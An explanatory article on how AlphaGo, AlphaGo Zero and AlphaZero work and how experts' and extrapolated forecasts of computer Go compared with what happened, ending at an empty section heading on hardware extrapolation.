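# What experts and developers expected of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and what happened

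## Computer Go and chess, and how the AlphaGo programs work

DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company owned by Google, developed AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In October 2015 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional Go player on the full-sized board without a head start. DeepMind then developed AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, and later AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Plaat (2020) writes in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that experts in computer games had expected grandmaster-level Go to be at least ten years off. AlphaZero's defeat of Stockfish, a leading chess program, also contradicted a widely held belief about which kind of search suits chess.

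Go comes from China and is more than 2,500 years old. In *AlphaGo*, the post announcing the program, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2016) put the number of players at over 40 million. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays in place unless the opponent surrounds and captures it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White receives compensation points (komi). DeepMind's matches used a komi of 7.5, and the half point rules out a draw.

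### Why the chess method failed at Go

In chess and Go, both players can see the whole position and nothing depends on chance, so in principle a computer could find perfect play by working back from every possible finished game. In practice, there are too many possible games. A game with about *b* legal moves per position and a length of about *d* moves has about *b*^*d* possible sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives *b* ≈ 35 and *d* ≈ 80 for chess, and *b* ≈ 250 and *d* ≈ 150 for Go. That makes roughly 10^123 sequences in chess and 10^360 in Go.

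Both numbers are far too large for any computer to search through, but IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Instead of searching the whole tree, chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and score the positions they reach with an evaluation function. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the AlphaZero paper, describes how this worked in the 2016 version of Stockfish. Its programmers chose which features of a position to score, such as the value of the pieces, their mobility, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Manual and automatic tuning gave each feature a weight, and the score was the weighted sum. This sum is accurate only in quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending, so Stockfish first ran a short extra search to play out any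 captures and checks.

Alpha-beta search determines which positions a program needs to score. It uses the minimax rule, which assumes that each side always picks its best move, and passes scores back up the tree accordingly. For example, a program may have found that White's move A is worth +1 against the best defence. If the first black reply it tries to move B leaves White at −2, it can skip Black's other replies to B, because Black can already hold White to −2 or less there and White can get +1 with A. This pruning doesn't change the result of the search. It saves the most work when the program tries good moves early, so chess programs contain many rules for ordering moves. Stockfish also took riskier shortcuts based on chess knowledge, such as cutting lines on the assumption that passing is worse than any real move.

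Neither half of this scheme carried over to Go. Before pruning, a search four moves deep covers about 1.5 million sequences in chess and about 3.9 billion in Go. Go programs also had no reliable way to score the positions they reached. A beginner can add up the rough values of chess pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and whether a group of them is an asset or already lost may depend on fighting dozens of moves later. According to Silver and colleagues in the AlphaGo paper, alpha-beta search had produced superhuman play in chess, checkers and Othello, but researchers believed that evaluating Go positions well enough for it was intractable.

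### Monte Carlo tree search

Computer Go advanced in 2006 with a method that needs no evaluation function. An unfinished Go game is hard to judge, so the program plays the position out to the end, where scoring is easy. It does this many times with fast, partly random moves and takes the share of wins as its estimate of the position. These fast games are called rollouts, or playouts.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses such results to grow a tree of moves. In each simulation, the program starts from the current position and moves down the tree, choosing at every step a move that has scored well or one that it has hardly tried. At the edge of the tree it adds a new position, plays the game out from there, and records the result at every position it passed through. After thousands of simulations the tree is deep along promising lines and shallow elsewhere, and the program usually plays the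 move it visited most. With unlimited simulations, the choice converges on perfect play.

Alpha-beta search scores a move by the best line of play for each side, whereas MCTS averages the results of everything it sampled below that move. Plaat, who wrote his thesis on game programs, recalls that MCTS looked odd to researchers trained in minimax. They thought it essential to try all moves, because a harmless-looking one may begin a deep attack. MCTS deliberately skipped some moves, yet it worked much better in Go. Playing strength rose sharply and then, in Plaat's account, stagnated for years around the level of a strong amateur.

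### Ranks, handicap stones and Elo ratings

Go players are ranked by kyu and dan. Beginners start at a high kyu number and count down to 1 kyu, then count up through the amateur dan grades. Professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9. Crazy Stone and Zen, the strongest commercial programs before AlphaGo, had reached amateur 6 dan on the online server KGS. When players of unequal strength meet, the weaker one usually takes Black and places several extra stones before the game begins. Players measure the gap in strength by the number of these handicap stones needed to make the game even, by custom about one for each amateur rank.

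The Elo scale, which comes from chess, measures the same thing with a number. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game (1 for a win, ½ for a draw) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A gap of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. AlphaGo became known through its match against Fan Hui, the reigning European champion and a professional 2 dan. Silver and colleagues rated him at 2,908 and the strongest version of AlphaGo, which ran on many machines at once, at 3,140. The gap is 232 points, and 232/400 = 0.58. Since 10^(−0.58) is about 0.263, AlphaGo's expected score is 1/1.263, or 79 per cent. On KGS, a gap of that size corresponds to roughly one amateur dan.

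AlphaGo and Fan Hui played ten games that week. AlphaGo won the five formal games 5–0 and the five informal games, which had faster time limits, 3–2. Eight wins in ten is close to what the ratings imply, but it does not confirm them, because the team included those games when it calculated the ratings. The 5–0 score is also not a precise measure of the gap between the players, since a player who wins 79 per cent of games will win five in a row about three times in ten.

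Ratings also depend on who played whom. A self-play Elo, calculated only from games between versions of one program, can be far too high because a new version may have become good mainly at beating the old one. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) write in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, that AlphaGo's ratings would be unrealistically high without results against human players, so they included those results in their main rating calculation. Chess ratings are also distorted because strong players draw so often that their ratings bunch together.

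### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo in 2015

AlphaGo kept MCTS and added two neural networks, which are functions with very many adjustable weights. They were convolutional networks, a type that had already done well at recognising images, and they treated the Go board as a 19-by-19 picture. The policy network took a position and gave a probability for each legal move. The value network took a position and gave one number, a prediction of who would win.

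The team first trained a 13-layer policy network to predict human moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS between players of 6 to 9 dan. Each update shifted the network's weights to make the human's move more probable. On positions held back from training, the network predicted the human's move 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best result from other groups. Small gains in this accuracy brought large gains in playing strength. The team also trained a much simpler policy for rollouts, which predicted the human's move only 24.2 per cent of the time but chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the full network needed 3 milliseconds.

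A network that predicts human moves does not necessarily pick the moves that win, so the next stage was reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, through self-play. A copy of the policy network played some 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. The team drew the opponents at random from a pool, to keep the network from fitting itself to a single rival. After each batch of 128 games it updated the weights ρ once, and every move in the batch contributed to the change by the rule

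Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ,

where p(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to move *a* in position *s*, and *z* is +1 if the player who made the move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The winner's moves thus became more likely and the loser's less likely. This is a crude way to assign credit, because a winner's blunders get the same reward as its good moves, but over many games the good moves turn up more often on the winning side. The new network beat the imitation network in more than 80 per cent of games. With no search at all, it also won 85 per cent of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network that had learned only from human moves had won 11 per cent against Pachi.

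The team trained the value network last, which researchers had thought was out of reach. When trained on complete human games, the network memorised them, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone but share one final result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated more than 30 million new self-play games and used only one position from each, which brought the errors to 0.226 and 0.234. A single evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as rollouts that used the reinforcement-learning network for every move, and took 15,000 times less computation.

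During a match, MCTS combines the networks. At each step down the tree, the simulation picks the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the move's average result so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The bonus steers the search first to moves that the network rates highly, then shrinks as visits increase, so the results count for more. When a simulation reaches a new position, half of the position's score comes from the value network and half from one fast rollout. AlphaGo played better when P came from the imitation network than when it came from the stronger network trained by self-play. The team guessed that this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one.

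DeepMind also measured AlphaGo with parts switched off. The full program on one machine had a rating of 2,890. The rating fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without rollouts. The policy network playing alone, with no search, reached 1,517. Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program, was rated 1,929. Search with the policy network and rollouts was therefore enough to pass every earlier program, and the value network added about 470 points. In the same tournament, the one-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Even after giving four handicap stones, it won 77 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone and 86 per cent against Zen.

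### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero left out

The AlphaGo that played the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 had larger networks than the earlier version, and its value network learned from games that the full program, including its search, had played against itself. DeepMind repeated this cycle of self-play and training several times. AlphaGo Zero trained only in this way.

Zero used no human games and started from random weights. It also dropped the handcrafted inputs. The 2015 networks had received 48 layers of information about each position, including counts of liberties (the empty points next to a group of stones) and whether a ladder (a long chasing sequence) would succeed. Zero received only the stones on the board, their placement over the previous seven moves, and whose turn it was. A single network with two outputs, move probabilities **p** and value *v*, replaced the separate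 policy and value networks. Zero had no rollouts, so the value output alone scored each new position. In DeepMind's post *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) argued that these simplifications helped but that the change in the training algorithm mattered most.

That algorithm puts the search inside the training. For each move of a self-play game, Zero ran 1,600 simulations of MCTS with its current network. The search produced its own probabilities **π**, which depend on how often it visited each move, and these usually favoured much stronger moves than the network's raw output. The game's result, *z*, became known at the end. Training then pulled the network towards what the search had preferred and what had actually happened, and the improved network made the next round of searches stronger. AlphaZero kept this scheme, and both programs minimised the same loss:

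l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² is the error in predicting the result. If the network gives *v* = 0.6 for a player who goes on to lose (z = −1), the term is 2.56, and it falls to zero as the prediction becomes correct. The term −**π**ᵀ log **p**, the cross-entropy, measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. If the search put 80 per cent on one move and 20 per cent on another, a network that split them evenly would score 0.69, and one that matched the search exactly would score 0.50, the lowest value possible in this case. The last term adds a small penalty for large weights θ, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games. The constant *c* in this term was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero.

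Search remained essential to the finished program. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues gave the final network an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move.

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some facts about Go. It was given the rules, and its network matched the grid of the board. Its training also used the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, which gives eight equivalent versions of every position. AlphaZero did not use these symmetries, since pawns in chess move only forwards. It also allowed for draws by estimating the expected result, with a loss counted as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1, whereas AlphaGo Zero had estimated only the chance of winning.

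The self-play procedure became simpler too. AlphaGo Zero had generated its games with the best network so far, and a new network replaced it only after winning more than 55 per cent of 400 test games against it. AlphaZero always used the latest network. DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings for Go but gave AlphaZero the same settings for all three games, except for the random noise that encourages exploration, which it scaled to the typical number of legal moves. It trained a separate network for each game. Silver and colleagues write that, besides the rules, AlphaZero's only domain knowledge was the grid layout of its inputs and outputs, the noise scale, and a maximum game length.

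### Events and scores

All scores are from the point of view of DeepMind's program. AlphaGo Master came between the Lee Sedol match and AlphaGo Zero. It shared Zero's network design and training algorithm but kept human games, handcrafted features and rollouts. It played the world number one, Ke Jie, at an event in Wuzhen, China. Hassabis and Silver (2017) described the event at its close in *AlphaGo's next move*.

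| Date | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 October 2015 (announced 27 January 2016) | AlphaGo v. Fan Hui, formal games | 5–0 |
| March 2016 (last game 15 March) | AlphaGo v. Lee Sedol, Seoul | 4–1 |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master v. leading professionals, online | 60–0 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master v. Ke Jie, Wuzhen | 3–0 |
| October 2017 (publication) | AlphaGo Zero v. the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
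| | AlphaGo Zero v. AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| December 2017 (publication) | AlphaZero v. Stockfish, chess | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| | AlphaZero v. Elmo, shogi | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| | AlphaZero v. AlphaGo Zero (three-day version), Go | 60–40 |

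## Dated predictions for computer Go before 2016

AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 was a much harder feat than its win over Fan Hui five months earlier. Lee was one of the best players in the world, while Fan was only among the top 600 to 700, according to *Human vs Machine*, a preview of the Lee match in CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research centre. People who made predictions about computer Go before 2016 often didn't say whether they meant beating a professional or beating the best players.

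### A hundred years, and a $1,000 bet

The longest forecast dates from July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a fan of Go, who thought it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. As evidence, he said that a reasonably intelligent person could beat all existing programs after a few months of learning the game. That was a fair description of programs in 1997, but it gave no information about how fast they would improve.

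The same article quoted David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs. Fotland called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and thought a program had to play "smart like a person". His program used about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic notions to pick five to ten moves to consider each turn. He gave no date for beating a champion. The Ing foundation in Taipei had offered $1.4 million to a program that could do so, and the offer was due to expire in 2000.

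Go programmers seem to have been more hopeful than Hut. In 1997 Darren Cook asked programmers and others when a program would first reach amateur 1 dan. The strongest programs were then around 1 kyu, according to the website computer-go.info. According to the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), Cook also collected guesses on when programs would beat world champions. John Tromp, a researcher who played at about 1 kyu, thought the answers too optimistic. He wondered whether people would repeat them with $1,000 at stake, and offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook accepted.

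They settled the bet in London in late December 2010, when Tromp beat Many Faces of Go four games to none. Most voters in a poll on a players' forum, *The Shodan Go Bet*, had expected this, with 22 of 36 backing Tromp and 7 the computer. Tromp played Zen in January 2012 and lost "comprehensively", according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*.

Tromp's forecast was the most testable of the early ones because it specified the human player, the length of the match, the deadline and the stake. It was right, with about a year to spare, but it concerned an ordinary club player. In March 2012 Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a professional 9 dan, with five handicap stones and then with four, so it was still several ranks short of an even game with him.

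### Feng-hsiung Hsu's ten years by brute force

In October 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, predicted that a machine would play Go at world-champion level within ten years. Unlike Hut, he gave a detailed argument for his date, and he set out his plan for the machine in *Cracking Go* (2007), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Hsu had moved to Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, where he was organising a student project to test the plan.

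Hsu started from chess, where each extra ply of search (one move by one player) had added 200 to 300 rating points to a program. Deep Blue looked 12 plies ahead in all variations, so he asked what it would take to do the same in Go. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the effective number of moves per position to about its square root, which in chess means from about 38 to about 6. Hsu wanted to add null-move pruning, a shortcut based on passing that Stockfish uses but Deep Blue did not. Used repeatedly within the search, it reduces the effective number to about the fourth root of the original. A Go position has roughly 200 legal moves, which would be reduced to about 3.8, so the Go tree would grow no faster than Deep Blue's chess tree had.

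The harder part was scoring the positions at the end of each line of play. To decide whether one group of stones will live or die, a program may have to search between a thousand and a million positions, and a typical game can contain more than ten such groups that affect one another. Hsu proposed storing the result of each local fight and reusing it until a move elsewhere interfered. He thought scoring a whole position might then take no more computation than solving one such fight.

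That still left Go needing up to a million times as much computation as chess, which Hsu expected better hardware to provide. He estimated a hundredfold gain over Deep Blue from a single modern chip, another hundredfold from running 480 of them in parallel, and another from ten more years of progress in chip manufacturing. Together, these gains would produce a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, searching more than 100 trillion positions per second.

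Hsu's deadline was October 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 months before it, and AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie five months before it. Hsu was about right on the date but wrong about the method. He favored brute-force search, which he said all the leading Go programmers belittled, and he doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part in beating the best humans. AlphaGo used MCTS, and its value network evaluated positions that Hsu had planned to resolve by searching. One reply to his article, *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, had already called Monte Carlo methods the obvious direction. Nobody built the machine Hsu described, so the accuracy of his date is weak evidence for his reasoning.

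### Rémi Coulom's ten years

For a 2014 Wired article, Alan Levinovitz watched the program Crazy Stone play a professional, Norimoto Yoda, with four handicap stones. Afterwards he asked the program's developer, Rémi Coulom, who had developed MCTS in 2006, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said. "But I do not like to make predictions." Wired published the article on 12 May, according to an item in the American Go E-Journal, *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014). The blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) reprinted the exchange two weeks later.

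Taken literally, Coulom's estimate of ten years meant 2024. AlphaGo beat a professional without a handicap 17 months after the article appeared, and beat Lee Sedol 22 months after it. Levinovitz suspected that ten years was too optimistic, and reported that many Go players doubted programs would ever reach that level. He also noted that Hsu had said much the same as Coulom in 2007, though Hsu's ten years ended in 2017. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, also gave computers ten years to surpass humans at chess, but they took forty.

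Coulom had reason for caution, since the gains from MCTS had slowed. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) described the situation in IEEE Spectrum that July. They had worked on Fuego, a program that beat one of the world's top professionals on a small 9-by-9 board in 2009. They expected programs to play as well as the human grand masters "eventually" but gave no year. They also wrote that learning through self-play had not proved effective in competitions where a program received only the rules of an unfamiliar game.

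A reader commenting on *The Mystery of Go* asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning on Go, which was closer to what DeepMind would do. The reader expected the approach to fall short of the best programs but to fail in interesting ways. Another reader guessed ten more years, but found the date hard to predict because so little money went into Go research.

### How one remark became the view of experts

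The website Big Think soon published a short digest of the Wired article that misstated Coulom's prediction. Coulom, a single programmer, had said "maybe ten years", but Big Think wrote that experts predicted computer dominance "at least 10 years out". The digest also included a reason that Coulom had not given, that the moves of top professionals become less predictable. In the Wired article, that observation came from Michael Harré, a cognitive scientist who had studied Go players and had offered no date.

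By the time DeepMind announced AlphaGo in January 2016, the prediction was generally attributed to more than one person. Hassabis and David Silver wrote in the announcement that experts had predicted it would take at least another ten years for a computer to beat an elite professional. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported on the same day that "many" had predicted at least ten more years. CNRS News also gave a figure of another ten years or so and attributed it to the world of artificial intelligence as a whole. None of the three named anyone who had made the prediction. Some may have been referring to experts other than Coulom, but his is the only dated statement by a named Go programmer that is clearly a source for it.

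The forecast in DeepMind's January 2016 announcement was about elite professionals, but the win reported there was against Fan Hui, whom many professionals could beat. The forecast was therefore still untested, and it failed only in March, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

Later articles treated Hut's remark similarly. *Notch one more for computers* attributes the hundred-year prediction to the New York Times article and does not name Hut. Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* names him, but presents his remark as an example of what critics in general thought after Deep Blue. Neither article mentions the programmers in Cook's survey, who had worked on the problem and predicted earlier dates.

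### Brundage's objection

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay from the day before the Lee Sedol match, Miles Brundage objected to the claim that experts had expected success at Go to take another decade. He knew of no rigorous effort to collect expert opinion on the future of computer Go, and he called such claims "arguably based on cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". Brundage named Coulom as one person who had predicted another decade, and recalled that he himself and others had called that prediction too pessimistic before DeepMind announced its result.

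Brundage also reported asking Michael Bowling in 2015, at the large artificial intelligence conference AAAI, how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program. Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said "a maximum of five years". Brundage's other example came from Alex Champandard, who described a gathering of game AI experts about a year before the essay. They had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go.

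The gathering set no date, but it identified a factor missing from Coulom's answer, the scale of investment. Before AlphaGo, one or two people wrote a typical Go program. Brundage estimated that DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, and the largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. A forecast made in 2014 could have been reasonable for the small teams of the time and still be wrong once a company invested on this scale. Coulom did not specify whether his forecast assumed small teams or a large investment, and Levinovitz did not ask him to in his question.

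Dates calculated from past playing strength, such as the one Hiroshi Yamashita calculated in 2011, are a separate kind of evidence. The errors below are for predictions that people simply stated, and are measured from March 2016, when a program beat one of the world's best players.

| Predictor | Date | Target | Predicted year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | July 1997 | A computer "beats humans" (level not given) | 2097 or later | At least 80 years too late |
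| John Tromp | 1997 | A program beats Tromp, an amateur, in a match | Not before 2011 | None; he lost in January 2012 |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | October 2007 | World-champion level | By 2017 | None; 19 months inside the limit |
| Rémi Coulom | May 2014 | A win against a professional without handicap | About 2024 | 8 to 9 years too late |
| Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto | July 2014 | Level of the human grand masters | "Eventually" | No date to test |
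| Michael Bowling | 2015 | Superhuman Go | By 2020 | None; about four years inside the limit |

Hsu and Bowling look better in the table partly because they gave upper limits. A prediction of "within ten years" is correct however soon the event happens. Coulom's "maybe ten years" is a central guess, which can be too early or too late. Bowling's five-year prediction would also have been correct if DeepMind had needed until 2019.

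### What a quoted prediction can show

Coulom's quotation is good evidence that the developer of one of the two strongest programs did not expect a machine to beat professionals soon, but poor evidence of how confident he was. Suppose he meant an even chance by May 2024, with the same chance of success in every month until then. The probability of a win by October 2015 would then be 1 − 0.5^(17/120), or about 9 per cent. A win that unlikely is notable, but it is far from proof that he understood the problem badly. If he instead thought a win before 2020 nearly impossible, his error was much worse.

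People also choose which forecasts to quote for a purpose. A hundred-year forecast makes a newspaper article about the game that computers cannot play more striking, even if it comes from an astrophysicist. The claim that experts thought a breakthrough was ten years away helps both the company announcing it and the reporters covering it. Brundage, by contrast, wanted to show that AlphaGo was less sudden than the press suggested. He reported Bowling's answer from a conversation, after he knew that a program had beaten a professional. By then, people who had privately said "twenty years" had little reason to come forward. His examples refute the idea of a consensus on ten years, but they cannot show what the typical expert believed.

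Statements of surprise are a useful check because they don't require anyone to have named a year. Fotland, who had been writing Go programs since before Deep Blue's victory, told Scientific American in January 2016 that the leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented". Brundage accepted that the result had surprised some experts, but thought this unremarkable because expert intuition about artificial intelligence has a poor record. So some Go programmers were surprised, even if there was little evidence for the ten-year figure.

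### The Go question in the 2016 expert survey

Researchers polled experts about Go shortly afterwards, but on a different question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the 1,634 researchers who published at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2015. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21 per cent) responded. One of the survey's 32 milestones was for AI to defeat the best Go players after training only on as many games as those players have played. The median answer was 17.6 years, or about the start of 2034.

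The forecast charted as "Go, 17.6 years" is for a program that beats the best players after learning from only about as many games as they have played. Experts made it two months after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. Grace and colleagues told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself and Lee Sedol about 50,000 in his life, so a program would have to learn from about 1/2,000 as many games as AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero did not meet this condition in 2017 either, because it learned from millions of games against itself instead of from human games. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey, repeated the question with the same comparison.

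Respondents in 2016 clearly considered the restriction severe. They gave a median of 6 years for beating the best human players at StarCraft 2, a fast strategy game with hidden information, and 3.6 years for winning the World Series of Poker. These figures are easier to interpret than remarks to a journalist because they come from a defined group answering a fixed question, though only 42 people answered the one on Go. Grace and colleagues worded the questions in two ways, asking some respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability and others for its probability by a given year. The two versions should be equivalent, but they produced different forecasts in every prediction question, and the published median averages over both.

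## What extrapolating past progress in Go predicted

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated from past progress in computer Go and concluded that programs would be superhuman in four years. Brundage, who reported this forecast in his essay of March 2016, counted it as one year off. Other people predicted dates in the 2020s from much the same history. A forecast date depends on how strong the best programs are, how fast they are improving, and how far above them the best humans stand, and the records of Go programs did not settle any of these.

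### Ranks of Go programs up to 2012

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) contains the fullest record of earlier progress in Go, along with data from other fields such as chess and the factoring of large numbers. Katja Grace, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades.

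The evidence for the early years is weak. Programs rarely entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings, and many of the early figures are guesses by David Fotland and contributors to a Go wiki. The Ing Cup, a competition for programs that ran until 2000, gives more reliable data. Its winner played against inseis, trainee professionals in their early teens, for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. The handicap that programs could win with fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but stayed the same for three years in another period. Overall, programs gained slightly less than a stone a year.

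In 1997 three inseis of about 6 dan each gave a program 11 stones, and two of them lost. A 6 dan who gives 11 stones is playing at the level of a 6 kyu, so computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* places the program at about 6 kyu. Elsewhere the same website puts the strongest programs of that time at about 1 kyu, five ranks higher. The starting point for extrapolating from the 1990s was therefore uncertain by several years of progress.

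The data improved once programs began to play many ranked games against people on KGS. Zen, which used MCTS, was ranked 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, a gain of four ranks in three years. If the best programs were 6 kyu in 1997, they had taken twelve years to gain the six ranks up to 1 dan, so MCTS more than doubled the pace. If they were already 1 kyu in 1997, they had gained only one rank in those twelve years, and the acceleration was larger still. An average of one stone a year does not show this acceleration.

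A program's KGS rank was only a rough guide to its strength against tournament players. One reader of the same blog post argued that Zen owed its rank to blitz games, in which people blunder and programs don't, and put its tournament strength at about European 3 dan. The blogger replied that a version of Zen playing slower games also held a 5 dan rank, but later accepted that a KGS 5 dan might equal a European 3 dan.

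Grace also estimated how much of the progress came from faster computers. Researchers had tested the programs Pachi, MoGo and FatMan with different numbers of simulations per move. Each doubling added about 100 Elo points, or an expected score of 64 per cent against the same program with half the computation, and the gain shrank as the programs got stronger. She concluded that hardware could account for about half of all progress in Go.

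Her study assumed that the effort put into programs was roughly stable over a few years, an assumption that mattered a great deal two years later. She had little direct data on effort but thought the assumption reasonable. Individuals, pairs and university groups wrote the Go programs, so a line fitted to their results is a forecast of what such groups would achieve next.

### The slowdown, and neural networks in late 2015

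Zen's progress slowed. In a poll that closed on 1 July 2011 in *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a discussion on a forum for Go players, 15 of 30 voters expected a program to hold 6 dan consistently in six months to a year, and four more expected it sooner. Zen was still at 5 dan in early 2012. By the time DeepMind tested AlphaGo against Zen and Crazy Stone in 2015, both had reached 6 dan, so Zen had gained one rank in about three years.

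Results against professionals improved even less. Zen beat Takemiya Masaki with four handicap stones in March 2012, and Crazy Stone also had four stones against Norimoto Yoda in 2014. Around the beginning of 2016, a Facebook program played a Korean 6-dan professional with four stones, and each won one game. These are few games against different opponents, but they show no sign that the gap narrowed in nearly four years.

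The Facebook program, darkforest, is an example of how quickly neural networks were changing Go programs outside DeepMind. Yuandong Tian of Facebook and Yan Zhu of Rutgers University had worked on it since May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) trained a 12-layer network on records of human games to predict the next three moves, whereas most earlier networks predicted only the next one.

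The change made little difference to prediction accuracy, the usual measure. Their network predicted the next human move about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 55.2 per cent for an earlier network from DeepMind. The difference in play was large. Against Pachi with 100,000 simulations per move, the best darkforest network won 72.6 per cent of games, while the DeepMind network had won 11.0 per cent. A forecaster who followed only prediction accuracy would have thought progress was nearly over.

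The first version started playing on KGS on 31 August 2015 and settled at 1 kyu to 1 dan. A second, released on 2 November, reached 2 dan, and a third reached a stable 3 dan. None of the three used search. An earlier network by Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey had an estimated strength of 4 to 5 kyu, based on games against other programs. Networks without search had therefore gained six or seven ranks in about a year.

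Tian and Zhu then combined their best network with MCTS. With 44 graphics processors and 75,000 simulations per move, this program held a stable 5-dan rank, the same level as Zen and Crazy Stone. With 64 graphics processors, it came third in the January 2016 KGS tournament. Tian and Zhu report that it would have come first if a time-management fault had not made it lose a game it was winning against Zen. That month, an experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range, and Brundage understood that its programmers had added neural networks.

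The best KGS rank, which most people tracked, did not pass its old level until January 2016, three months after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. But anyone watching the networks alone could have noticed a change of pace in the autumn of 2015.

### Different dates from the same history

Yamashita's estimate of four years from 2011 pointed to 2015. Also in 2011, a player in the *Computers reach 5d on KGS* discussion, impressed that Zen had gone from 1 dan to 5 dan in about two years, thought better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away, or 2021. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that programs had recently been gaining about one dan a year and, if this continued, might beat the world champion in about a decade, around 2024. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI for which Grace also wrote, judged from her data that Go programs were "not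 yet superhuman, but getting close". Its article, *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, was written before AlphaGo and gave no year.

Bostrom and Grace agreed on the rate of progress, so the rate alone can't explain why the predictions differed. The remaining gap was at least as uncertain. Zen's win over Takemiya suggests that the best program in 2012 was about four stones behind a strong professional. Counting ranks instead gives eleven steps from amateur 5 dan to the top professional rank (two amateur and nine professional), or ten from 6 dan. At one step a year, ten steps take a decade. This count exaggerates the gap because the top grades seem to be closer together than the lower ones, as Grace (2020) observes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

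The table below shows the year in which programs would have matched top professionals, for each combination of three speeds and these two distances. All the projections start from March 2012.

| Speed | Four stones to go | Eleven grades to go |
|---|---|---|
| Four ranks in three years (Zen, 2009–2012) | 2015 | 2020 |
| One rank a year (Grace's long-run average) | 2016 | 2023 |
| One rank in three years (2012–2015) | 2024 | 2045 |

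The six dates span thirty years, though all come from defensible readings of the same record. Yamashita's date matches the fastest rate of progress and the smallest gap to close. Coulom's 2014 estimate of "maybe ten years", which he described as a guess, matches the slow rate and the small gap.

The 2016 entry matches the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but this is weak evidence for the method, because the programs whose ranks produced the line did not follow it. At the start of 2016 they still needed a four-stone handicap against professionals, and AlphaGo, which closed the gap, was not one of them. Brundage thought that Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the calculation in 2015, which would have made the prediction less accurate.

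### Brundage's extrapolation from hardware

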